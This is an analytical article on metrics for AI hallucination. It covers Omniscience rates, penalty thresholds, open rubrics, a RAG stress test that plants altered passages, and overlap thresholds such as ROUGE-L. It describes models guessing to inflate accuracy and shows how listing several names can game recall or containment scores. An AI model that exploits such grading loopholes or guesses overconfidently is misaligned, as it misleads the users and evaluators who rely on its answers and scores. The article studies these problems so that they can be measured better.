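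The per-answer error rate has a similar weakness, because a model can improve it by answering only the questions it finds easiest. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, compared ways of making small models abstain more. One model, Qwen2.5-3B, originally answered 55.5% of a set of trivia questions correctly and 40.5% incorrectly. With self-consistency, in which the model generates several answers and abstains if they disagree, it answered 14.8% correctly and 1.7% incorrectly. Its per-answer error rate fell from 42% to 10%, but it abstained on nearly three quarters of the questions it had previously got right.

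The Omniscience rate does not measure how much a model knows. For example, in early December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, at 4%. Next was LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, at 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, with an accuracy of 79%.

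Those two figures give an approximate Omniscience rate for Fable 5.2. If it answered 79% of questions correctly and its right answers exceed its wrong ones by 67 points, it answered about 12% incorrectly. The remaining 9% were abstentions or partly correct answers. Its rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%, although the published figures are rounded and the true value could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. So the model with the best net score has a hallucination rate about seven times that of LFM3-1.7B.

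Both figures can be right because they cover very different sets of questions. Fable 5.2's rate covers only the fifth or so of the questions that it failed to answer correctly, while a small model's rate covers most of the benchmark. LFM3-1.7B's 8% rate means that it answered at most 8% of all the questions incorrectly, but the answers it gave could still be unreliable. If a model with that rate had an accuracy of 5% (an invented figure), it would get 7.6% of the questions wrong, and 60% of the answers it gave would be false. About 13% of Fable 5.2's answers are false.

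OpenAI offers a plausible reason why a small model can do well here. A model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little ability has to estimate whether its answer is right. A strong model is also likely to have partial knowledge and a plausible-sounding wrong answer on the questions it fails. An Omniscience rate of 57% therefore doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 is worse than LFM3-1.7B at recognizing ignorance on the same question. Testing that would require comparing the two models on questions that neither can answer.

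The same pattern appeared in the benchmark's first results, from November 2025. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, which implies that it answered more questions wrong (about 22%) than right. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with a hallucination rate of 48% and an accuracy of 36%. On a later leaderboard for the original question set by Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%.

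The hallucination rates of 73% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 57% for Fable 5.2 come from different versions of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, so the drop may not mean that Anthropic reduced the rate. Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions to 3,000, removed those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. The grader is also a different model from the one in the original paper.

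### When a correct answer makes the rate worse

Accuracy and the Omniscience rate together give a much better picture than either does alone, and they determine the overall error rate:

$$\frac{i}{N}=(1-\text{accuracy})\times\text{Omniscience rate}$$

For Fable 5.2, that is 21% × 57%, or 12%. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on nine benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%.

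Adding them up like this can lower a strong model's index even when it gives more correct answers and no more wrong ones. Suppose that Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it now abstains on, and otherwise stayed the same. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, which adds 0.10 points to the index. It would still get 12% of the questions wrong, but these would now be 12 out of 20 non-correct responses instead of 12 out of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. That takes about 0.14 points off the index, for a net loss of about 0.04 points.

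This happens only when accuracy and the hallucination rate are both high. With gpt-5-thinking-mini's counts, the same improvement would raise the index. Real improvements also tend to turn some wrong answers into right ones, which lowers the hallucination rate. Still, the example is a reason to treat the Omniscience rate as a description of how a model behaves when it fails, rather than as a quantity for developers to minimize.

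Partly correct answers cause a smaller problem of the same kind, because they count in the denominator of the Omniscience rate but not in the numerator. In an example from Jackson and colleagues' grader instructions, the reference answer for a company's profit is 28 million dollars, and "28.1 million" counts as partly correct because it is more detailed. A model that switched from "28 million" to "28.1 million" would lower both its accuracy and its hallucination rate.

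### "Misleading rate" and other near-namesakes

Some rates with similar names measure something else entirely. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, report a "misleading rate" for 15 systems that answer questions from documents. They calculate it as follows:

1. They ask a model each question without any documents and keep the questions that it answers correctly.
2. They take a passage that supports the correct answer and change one statement so that it supports a false answer instead.
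3. They ask the question again with the altered passage.
4. The misleading rate is the share of the kept questions on which the model now gives the planted false answer and not the correct one.

In one case, a model answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. The researchers then gave it a passage altered to support "Uncharted". The model kept its answer when the prompt allowed it to rely on its own knowledge. It switched to "Uncharted" when the prompt told it to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they appeared mistaken. The instruction generally had a large effect. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 gave the planted answer about 20% of the time when told to trust the documents and about 8% of the time when free to overrule them.

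The denominator differs between models because it includes only the questions each model answered correctly without documents. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without documents and switches to the planted answer on 10 of them, while another answers 90 correctly and switches on 18. Their misleading rates are 25% and 20%, so the second model looks better, although it loses more correct answers to the altered passages. Zhou and colleagues caution that a low misleading rate need not mean higher accuracy.

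These errors are also doubtful examples of fabrication. A model that repeats a planted answer makes a false statement, but the statement has a source, and in the stricter condition the model has done what the prompt asked. "Uncharted" is a good answer when judged by faithfulness to the passage. The misleading rate is a useful measure of how easily a document can overturn a correct answer, but it should be reported separately from the rates above.

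### From a penalty to a threshold

All the scores discussed so far include an implicit price for a wrong answer. To make the price explicit, suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. L is then the harm of a wrong answer in units of the benefit of a right one. If the model has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score for answering is q − L(1 − q). Answering pays better than abstaining when this is above zero:

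$$q-L(1-q)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q>\frac{L}{1+L}=t$$

Kalai and colleagues call *t* the correctness threshold. With no penalty it is 0, so any guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. The penalty for a given threshold is L = t/(1 − t), so someone who wants a model to answer only when it is at least 95% sure should set the penalty at 19.

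The same incentive can be created by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*, the model should again answer only when its probability of being right is above *t*. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* turns this into the penalty scheme. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward for explaining the rule to a model, because "abstaining earns 75% credit" directly implies that one should be more than 75% sure before answering.

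With this derivation, we can compare the earlier measures by asking when a model would score higher by answering than by abstaining.

| Measure | An answer helps, on average, if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0% |
| F-score | Half the model's current F-score |
| Net score | 50% |
| Per-answer error rate | The share of the model's answers that are right so far |
| Overall error rate | Never helps |
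| Omniscience rate | Never helps |

The entry for the F-score follows from its formula. Replacing an abstention with an answer adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator, so the score rises if 2q is greater than F. At gpt-5-thinking-mini's F-score of 30%, any guess with more than a 15% chance of being right would be expected to raise the score. The threshold never exceeds 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models, whose guesses are most often wrong. This makes the F-score a poor choice for anyone who mainly wants to discourage fabrication.

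The error rates have the opposite fault. A model could minimize its overall error rate or its Omniscience rate by never answering. The per-answer error rate has a threshold that rises with the model's own success, from 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini to about 90% for Qwen2.5-3B with self-consistency. This variation would be hard to justify to a user, because a wrong answer does the same harm whichever model gives it.

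Most influential benchmarks report accuracy, which has a threshold of zero. OpenAI illustrates how this rewards guessing with a model that doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, and if it says "I don't know", it has none. Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that feature on popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is small. WildBench's 10-point scale puts responses that don't help the user at 3 or 4 and "fair" responses with some factual errors or hallucinations at 5 or 6, so a made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

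### What happens when the model knows the penalty

A penalty that researchers apply after a model has answered can change the model's rank but can't affect its answers. AA-Omniscience partly addresses this with a prompt stating that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, but the prompt doesn't specify how much better. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the full scoring rule with each question, which they call an "open rubric".

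They first show how much a model's behaviour depends on such instructions by running GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on all of SimpleQA twice, once as usual and once telling the models that wrong answers would not be penalized.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rubric | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rubric | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
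| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With no rubric, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it guesses while GPT-5-mini abstains. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate.

The instruction also raised GPT-5-mini's overall error rate from 21% to 77% and its Omniscience rate from 25% to 98% on the same questions. A hallucination rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt, and comparing two models means little if they received different instructions about guessing. The share of questions GPT-5-mini answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. If its other answers stayed the same, roughly one in eleven of the new guesses was correct, so abstaining on those questions would have scored better under any penalty above about 0.1 per wrong answer.

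Kalai and colleagues ran the main experiment in February 2026 on four stronger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether a developer looking at the scores would adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers a question twice, then gives the first answer if it judges the two consistent and abstains otherwise.

They compared each model with and without this consistency check, giving it either no rubric or a stated penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9. In the table, the score before each arrow is without the check and the score after it is with the check. The "unstated" column shows scores under a penalty of 1 that the models had not been told about.

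| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's ordinary accuracy, so a developer who cared about leaderboards would leave it out. But it raised every model's score under a stated rubric, at penalties of 3 and 9 as well as the two in the table.

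The first two columns also give the share of wrong answers, since the net score is accuracy minus errors. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check reduced wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to 9% but lowered accuracy by 10 points. For GPT-5, it reduced wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. Dividing the accuracy lost by the errors avoided gives the penalty per wrong answer at which the check leaves the score unchanged, which is between about 0.2 and 0.5 for the four models. The check is therefore worthwhile, or at worst neutral, if a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a right answer does good.

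The results don't cleanly show that open rubrics fix the incentive. When the stated penalty was zero, the models were told never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains in that column come from having two attempts, not from abstention. The check also scores better in the "unstated" column, so at a penalty of 1, the penalty itself reverses the ranking, whether or not the model knows about it.

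Stating the penalty lets the model adapt. Without the check, Grok 4 scored 0.02 when it wasn't told about the penalty and 0.22 when it was, and GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 also adapted in the other direction. When told that errors carried no penalty, it raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, so it had been withholding answers that were sometimes right.

The models did not adapt enough to the stated penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the rubric made answering worthwhile only when the model was more than 75% sure. This is good evidence of overconfidence, which accuracy alone could not provide because guessing never lowers the score when the penalty is zero.

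### One penalty or several?

A penalty of 1 has several advantages for a benchmark that needs a single headline number. Everyone can calculate the score in the same way, the score has a natural zero, and developers can't pick a penalty that favours their own models. Jackson and colleagues chose it because they wanted one measure that reflects both knowledge and the tendency to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues don't think the corresponding threshold of 50% suits every case, but they call it arguably better than the usual threshold of zero.

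Jackson and colleagues are also concerned that a model that abstained on every question would get a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their first results. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0. But ranking a model that always abstains so highly isn't obviously a defect, because 33 of the 36 models gave more wrong answers than right ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, a user would have been better off without those 33 models. The lower penalty makes sense only if wrong answers do less harm than that, and the ranking can't show whether they do.

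The more serious objection is that the harm from a wrong answer depends on what the answer is for. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Even for the elevator, a limit that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low. In announcing AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues similarly write that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that may fail can be useful in other tasks, such as programming a new feature. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, so a failed attempt does little harm, whereas a false date may go unnoticed.

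The results for Qwen2.5-3B show how much the choice of penalty can change a ranking. Altinisik and colleagues tested the original model and several methods of getting it to abstain, including self-consistency, knowledge probing and their own method, VeriFY. Knowledge probing trains the model to abstain on questions it previously got wrong. VeriFY trains the model to test its first answer with a further question before deciding whether to answer. The table applies Kalai and colleagues' four penalties to the published shares of right and wrong answers, using one version of VeriFY. The scores are c − L × i, in points per 100 questions.

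| Version of Qwen2.5-3B | Correct | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.5% | 40.5% | **55.5** | 15.0 | −66.0 | −309.0 |
| VeriFY | 50.0% | 13.7% | 50.0 | **36.3** | 8.9 | −73.3 |
| Knowledge probing | 33.5% | 5.7% | 33.5 | 27.8 | **16.4** | −17.8 |
| Self-consistency | 14.8% | 1.7% | 14.8 | 13.1 | 9.7 | **−0.5** |

Which of the four versions is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so the methods for reducing hallucination can't be ranked until a penalty is chosen. The original model is best if the penalty is below about 0.2, VeriFY from there to about 2.1, knowledge probing up to about 4.7, and self-consistency up to about 8.7. Above that, a program that always abstained would beat all four.

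Altinisik and colleagues rank the methods by their own score, "Hallucination F1", which gives VeriFY 82.0%, knowledge probing 70.5% and self-consistency 41.2%. Unlike SimpleQA's F-score, it combines selective accuracy with the share of known questions that the model still answers. A question counts as known if the original model got it right. Abstaining on a question that the original model got wrong therefore doesn't lower the score, which is an improvement on SimpleQA's formula. But a lucky guess by the original model also counts as knowledge, so a method that removes the guess loses credit. The score still fixes a trade-off between errors and abstentions without stating it as a penalty.

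The table treats each version's answers as fixed, but a model told the penalty might answer more questions at L = 0 and fewer at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues want to test this ability by asking the same questions under several stated penalties. A model that does well across the whole range can control when it abstains, so a user could choose the level of caution.

They acknowledge that their proposal makes a test less like ordinary use, because real users hardly ever say how sure a model should be before it answers. A model might follow a stated threshold of 90% perfectly and still, when no threshold is stated, answer a question about an elevator's capacity as casually as one about an acronym. A test without a stated rubric could check whether the model recognizes for itself which errors would be serious, but its designers would have to decide how serious each one is. OpenAI's published rules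 for its models don't help much with that. As Kalai and colleagues point out, the rules rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify how much better each is than the next.

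## How does an overlap threshold turn an answer into a verdict?

Every rate and penalty so far requires each answer to be labelled right or wrong. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use a model judge for this. Much of the research on detecting hallucinations instead uses a program that compares the words of the response with those of the reference answer and computes an overlap score from 0 to 1. The program labels the response wrong if the score is below a cut-off, the overlap threshold τ. This method takes almost no compute and always gives the same response the same label. But it measures only shared words, and a wrong answer can share proportionally more words with the reference than a right one does.

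### From two texts to a score

Two of the usual scores come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Both scores ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". AllenNLP's *squad*, a software module that reuses the official scoring functions, also converts text to lower case and removes extra spaces. After this normalisation, "The Beatles!" and "beatles" count as the same answer.

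Suppose that, after normalisation, the response has *m* words, the reference has *k* words, and the two have *c* words in common. A program can then compare them in several ways:

- Exact match is 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise.
- Token F1 ignores the order of the words. It combines precision, the share of the response's words that are in the reference (c/m), with recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the response (c/k). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.
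- ROUGE-L, which researchers first used to grade summaries, does take order into account. It replaces *c* with *L*, the length of the longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.
- Overlap recall uses c/k alone (or L/k), so extra words in the response make no difference.
- Containment asks whether the whole reference answer appears in the response as one unbroken string.

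The formulas for the two scores that take the response's length into account simplify to

$$F_1=\frac{2c}{m+k}\qquad\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2L}{m+k}$$

If a question has several reference answers, the program normally keeps the best score. The table applies the five rules to a question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, "Which British Prime Minister was the 1st Earl of Stockton?" The reference answer is "Harold Macmillan". ROUGE-L programs usually leave articles in the text, which explains the small difference in the last row.

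| Response | Right? | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | Recall | Contained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Harold Macmillan." | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| "Macmillan" | Yes | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | No |
| "Macmillan, Harold" | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | No |
| "Harold Wilson" | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| "Harold Wilson, not Macmillan" | No | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 | No |
| "The 1st Earl of Stockton was Harold Macmillan, who served as Prime Minister from 1957 to 1963" | Yes | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 1 | Yes |

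Rajpurkar and colleagues averaged F1 over all the questions instead of applying a threshold, so a nearly right answer earned partial credit. Even when they scored one person's answers against other people's, exact match was only 77.0%, while the average F1 was 86.8%. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as when one person wrote "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough". That pair has an F1 of 0.67, which a threshold would turn into either a pass or a fail.

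### A wrong answer that outscores a right one

"Harold Wilson" shares one of its two words with "Harold Macmillan", so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The long correct answer has 16 words, excluding the article, and contains both words of the reference. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 2/16, which gives an F1 of 4/18, or 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, both labels are wrong. The program accepts Wilson, a false negative, and labels the correct sentence a fabrication, a false positive. No threshold labels both answers correctly, because the wrong answer has the higher score. Both answers pass if τ is below 0.22 and both fail if it is above 0.5, so one label is wrong in either case. Between those values, both labels are wrong.

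The correct sentence has 93 characters, close to the average of 96 that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) got in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* when they asked models for "a single brief but complete sentence". Even a much shorter sentence can fail. For their question about which European country has fado as its national music, the reference answer is "Portugal". The answer "Fado is the national music of Portugal" has an F1 of 2/7, or 0.29, just under the threshold.

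Wrong answers that overlap with the right one, like "Harold Wilson", are not rare, because wrong answers tend to be of the same type as right ones. "University of Cambridge" scores 0.67 against "University of Oxford". "George H. W. Bush" scores 0.86 against "George W. Bush", so a program would accept the father for the son at any commonly used threshold. In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The wrong one scores 0.5 if the names are written as two words.

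### How long can a right answer be?

The Stockton example follows from a general limit. If a right answer contains all *k* words of the reference, then c = k, and its F1 depends only on the two lengths. It passes when

$$\frac{2k}{m+k}\ge\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m\le k\left(\frac{2}{\tau}-1\right)$$

Under token F1, an answer that contains both words of a two-word reference can be up to 11 words long and still pass at τ = 0.3, or up to 6 words long at τ = 0.5. ROUGE-L has the same limits if the reference words appear in the right order, but it usually counts articles towards the length.

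A wrong answer that shares only *c* of the *k* words can also pass, but only when m ≤ 2c/τ − k. The next table gives both limits for a two-word reference and a wrong answer that shares one of those words.

| Threshold (score must be at least τ) | Longest right answer that passes | Longest wrong answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 words | 18 words |
| 0.2 | 18 words | 8 words |
| 0.3 | 11 words | 4 words |
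| 0.5 | 6 words | 2 words |

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would make the program accept the 16-word sentence about Macmillan, but also the wrong answer "I believe that it was Harold Wilson". Raising it just above 0.5 would reject "Harold Wilson", but also any right answer longer than five words. Overlap thresholds therefore work well only when responses are about as short as the reference answers.

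The limit also depends on the dataset. At τ = 0.3, a right answer can pass with up to 5 words if the reference has one word, and up to 28 if it has five. Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *INSIDE* that answers in TriviaQA are mostly one or two words long, while those in SQuAD and in CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, are longer. A model that answers every question in a 12-word sentence could therefore fail most of TriviaQA and pass much of CoQA, even if it is no less accurate on TriviaQA.

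*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) shows that repeating an answer can change its ROUGE score without changing the facts. "Harold Macmillan" scores 1, but the same name written three times scores 0.5, because the repeated words lengthen the response without matching anything new.

### "At least 0.5" or "above 0.5"?

Because answers are short, many scores fall exactly on 0.5. A two-word name that shares one word with a two-word reference scores 0.5, as "Harold Wilson" does against the reference "Harold Macmillan". The correct response "It was Prime Minister Harold Macmillan" has six words and also scores 0.5, with an F1 of 4/8. Both answers pass if the rule is "at least 0.5" and fail if it is "above 0.5", so each rule labels one of the two correctly. If a paper reports only "a threshold of 0.5", readers can't reproduce its labels for such answers.

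Ties are less common at a threshold of 0.3, because an answer that contains the whole reference can score exactly 0.3 only if the reference's word count is a multiple of three. For example, a 17-word answer that contains a three-word name scores 0.3. A threshold of 1.0 accepts perfect matches if the rule is "at least 1.0" but accepts nothing if the rule is "above 1.0".

### Where 0.3 and 0.5 came from

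Kuhn and colleagues (2023) set the precedent for 0.3 in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They proposed a detector that samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary. To test it on about 16,000 questions, they counted a model's answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. They then read 200 answers from each of their two datasets and found that the automatic labels were right for 96% of those from TriviaQA and 89% of those from CoQA.

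Their set-up helps explain why such a low threshold worked. They used OPT models, which continue a text and have no training as chatbots. For TriviaQA, the prompt contained ten example questions with answers such as "James Stewart" and "Crawford", and the researchers cut off anything the model wrote after its answer. A model that imitates those examples answers in two or three words, well below the 11-word limit, whereas a chatbot that answers in full sentences can easily exceed it.

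Later researchers adopted the method with various thresholds. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan and colleagues, 2023), which included chatbots among the models it tested, used 0.5 for its main results and reported results for 0.3 in an appendix, citing Kuhn and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also used 0.5, although they too cite Kuhn and colleagues as a precedent for using ROUGE-L. *Semantic Density* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2024) kept 0.3. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) reported results for three thresholds, using both ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1, which counts shared words in any order, much like token F1.

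Farquhar and colleagues used token F1 with a threshold of 0.5, but only in an additional experiment where models had to answer as briefly as possible. For sentence-length answers they used GPT-4 as the judge because, they write, the overlap with a short reference is "invariably too small". So within about a year of introducing the 0.3 rule, Kuhn was part of a team that no longer used word overlap to judge the kind of answer chatbots normally give.

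| Study | Score | An answer counts as correct if the score is | Other thresholds tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | ROUGE-L | above 0.3 | above 0.5; exact match |
| Duan and colleagues | ROUGE-L | above 0.5 | 0.3, among others |
| Chen and colleagues | ROUGE-L | above 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Qiu and Miikkulainen | ROUGE-L | above 0.3 | from 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Aichberger and colleagues | ROUGE-L and ROUGE-1 | at least 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0 | none preferred |
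| Farquhar and colleagues | Token F1, short answers only | above 0.5 | GPT-4 judges longer answers |

Duan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also used a score that compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. Duan and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5 and Chen and colleagues at 0.9, but these numbers are not on a common scale because the two teams used different models to compute the similarity. Valjakka and colleagues describe another study, by Yin and colleagues in 2024, that used a ROUGE-L threshold of "at least 0.5" and repeated the analysis with "at least 0.3".

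Later papers sometimes misreport these choices. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, list 0.5 as the threshold of Kuhn and colleagues and 0.3 as that of Farquhar and colleagues, which reverses the two. Janiak and colleagues use ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and cite Farquhar and colleagues for it, but that paper describes neither the score nor the threshold. A researcher who applied a threshold of 0.3 to token F1, believing that Farquhar and colleagues had done so, would count "Harold Wilson" as correct, although it is wrong under the rule they actually used.

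The threshold also strongly affects the measured error rate. Kuhn and colleagues scored the same answers from their largest model under several rules. The table gives the share of answers each rule labels wrong, calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Rule for a correct answer | TriviaQA: labelled wrong | CoQA: labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3 | 49.4% | 17.6% |
| ROUGE-L above 0.5 | 54.4% | 23.4% |
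| Exact match | 60.6% | 35.4% |

For short answers, the threshold matters far more than whether the score takes word order into account. On CoQA, the error rate doubles from the most lenient rule to the strictest. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the label of about 400 of the 8,000 TriviaQA answers. Some of these are probably long correct answers and others wrong names that share a word with the reference, since a score of exactly 0.5 passes at the 0.3 threshold but fails at 0.5. With the threshold at 0.5, switching between ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, and ROUGE-1, which does not, changed the error rate by only 0.1 percentage points on TriviaQA and 0.2 on CoQA.

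Kuhn and colleagues considered their results fairly insensitive to the rule because they were comparing detectors, whose scores changed little. The table doesn't support the same conclusion about how often the model is wrong.

### Looking for the reference inside the answer

Containment, which counts a response as correct if it contains any of the question's reference answers, avoids the length limit. Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2024) chose it in *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* because language models can be verbose, and they converted the texts to lower case before comparing them. To check the rule, the three researchers each independently labelled 100 random TriviaQA responses from Falcon-40B. The rule agreed with the majority label in 98 cases.

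That is a very good result for such a simple rule, although it comes from one model and one dataset. By the same rule, Falcon-40B answered about two thirds of its TriviaQA questions correctly, so a program that labelled every response "correct" would have agreed with the researchers in roughly 67 of the 100 cases. With a sample of this size, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 93% and just over 99%.

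The two failures went in opposite directions. In one, the question was which of the Amazonian queen Hippolyte's possessions Hercules had to produce. The reference answer was "Magical Girdle", and the model's response included "the girdle of Hippolyte". People accepted this, but the rule labelled it a hallucination because the word "magical" was missing. Any correct answer worded differently from the reference can produce this kind of false positive. Token F1 would not have helped, since the 20-word response shares only one word with the reference and scores 0.09.

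The other failure was on the Earl of Stockton question, which Falcon-40B merely repeated. The rule labelled this response correct because it contains "Earl of Stockton", one of the accepted answers. The dataset accepts both that and "Harold Macmillan" because they are names for the same man.

Alternative names like this one, known as aliases, are usually helpful. *What's in a Name?* (2021) found that 93% of TriviaQA's answers are entities such as people and places, which often have several names. It also found that accepting aliases raised exact-match scores more on TriviaQA than on the other two datasets it tested. But an alias that appears in the question can make any overlap score useless. "Harold Macmillan was the 1st Earl of Stockton" and "Harold Wilson was the 1st Earl of Stockton" both have seven words after normalisation, including the three words of the alias "Earl of Stockton".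 Each therefore has an F1 of 6/10 and passes the containment test. A simple precaution is to remove any reference answer that occurs in the question.

Containment also ignores whatever else the response claims. "Paris, founded in 1887" contains "Paris", so it passes, although its false date makes it a fabrication under the factual-correctness criterion. "It was certainly not Harold Macmillan" also passes when the reference answer is "Harold Macmillan", even though it rejects that answer. If the program searches for characters rather than whole words, it also finds "Rome" in "Jerome".

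### Passing by listing many answers

Overlap recall has the same weakness, because it doesn't penalize extra words. Santilli and colleagues tested a strict version that requires every word of the reference to appear in the response in the right order. They found it much less sensitive to length than ROUGE-L's F1 score, but warned that a model can score well by giving several wrong answers alongside the right one.

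Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the earl being Macmillan, and 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% to four other prime ministers. If these probabilities are accurate and the model names only its top candidate on many such questions, it will be right 40% of the time. If it lists all five names each time, the list will include the right one 90% of the time. Under a recall or containment rule, listing all five cuts its error rate from 60% to 10%, even though its probabilities are the same and the user has to choose among five names.

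Token F1 limits this trick but doesn't prevent it. A list of *n* two-word names that includes the right one normally has an F1 of 2/(n + 1). "Anthony Eden, Harold Macmillan, Harold Wilson, Edward Heath, James Callaghan" scores 0.33 and passes at a threshold of 0.3, while the 16-word sentence that correctly identifies Macmillan fails. A list of two names passes even if the score has to be above 0.5.

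Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for a single answer in a fixed field and rejecting any response that puts more than one name there. For free text, they need a rule like SimpleQA's, which requires a correct response to contain the reference answer and not contradict it. A program can check the first condition by searching for words, but the second requires a grader that understands what the response asserts.

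## How closely do overlap labels and model judges match human judgement?

A model judge can grade the claims in a response instead of counting shared words, but it applies its own standard for what counts as wrong. To see how often each method labels answers correctly, Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to factual questions. They compared the human labels with those from several similarity scores, a model that tests whether one text follows from another, and seven model judges.

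### The human labels

The researchers drew 300 questions at random, about a hundred each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (whose questions invite a common misconception). Three small open-weight models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. These are the generators, the models whose answers need labels. Their system prompt was just "You are a helpful assistant", so they often answered in several sentences.

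One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, which allows true additions but no false details. The annotator compared each answer with the reference and, if that wasn't enough, consulted Wikipedia or searched the web. By these labels, 51.0% of Mistral's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44.7% of Llama's and 38.0% of Gemma's. HotpotQA had the highest rate of the three datasets, at 72.3%, while the other two had rates of about 30%.

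A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two annotators' agreement (κ = 0.81) is a reasonable standard for judging the automatic methods.

### Overlap works best with a threshold near zero

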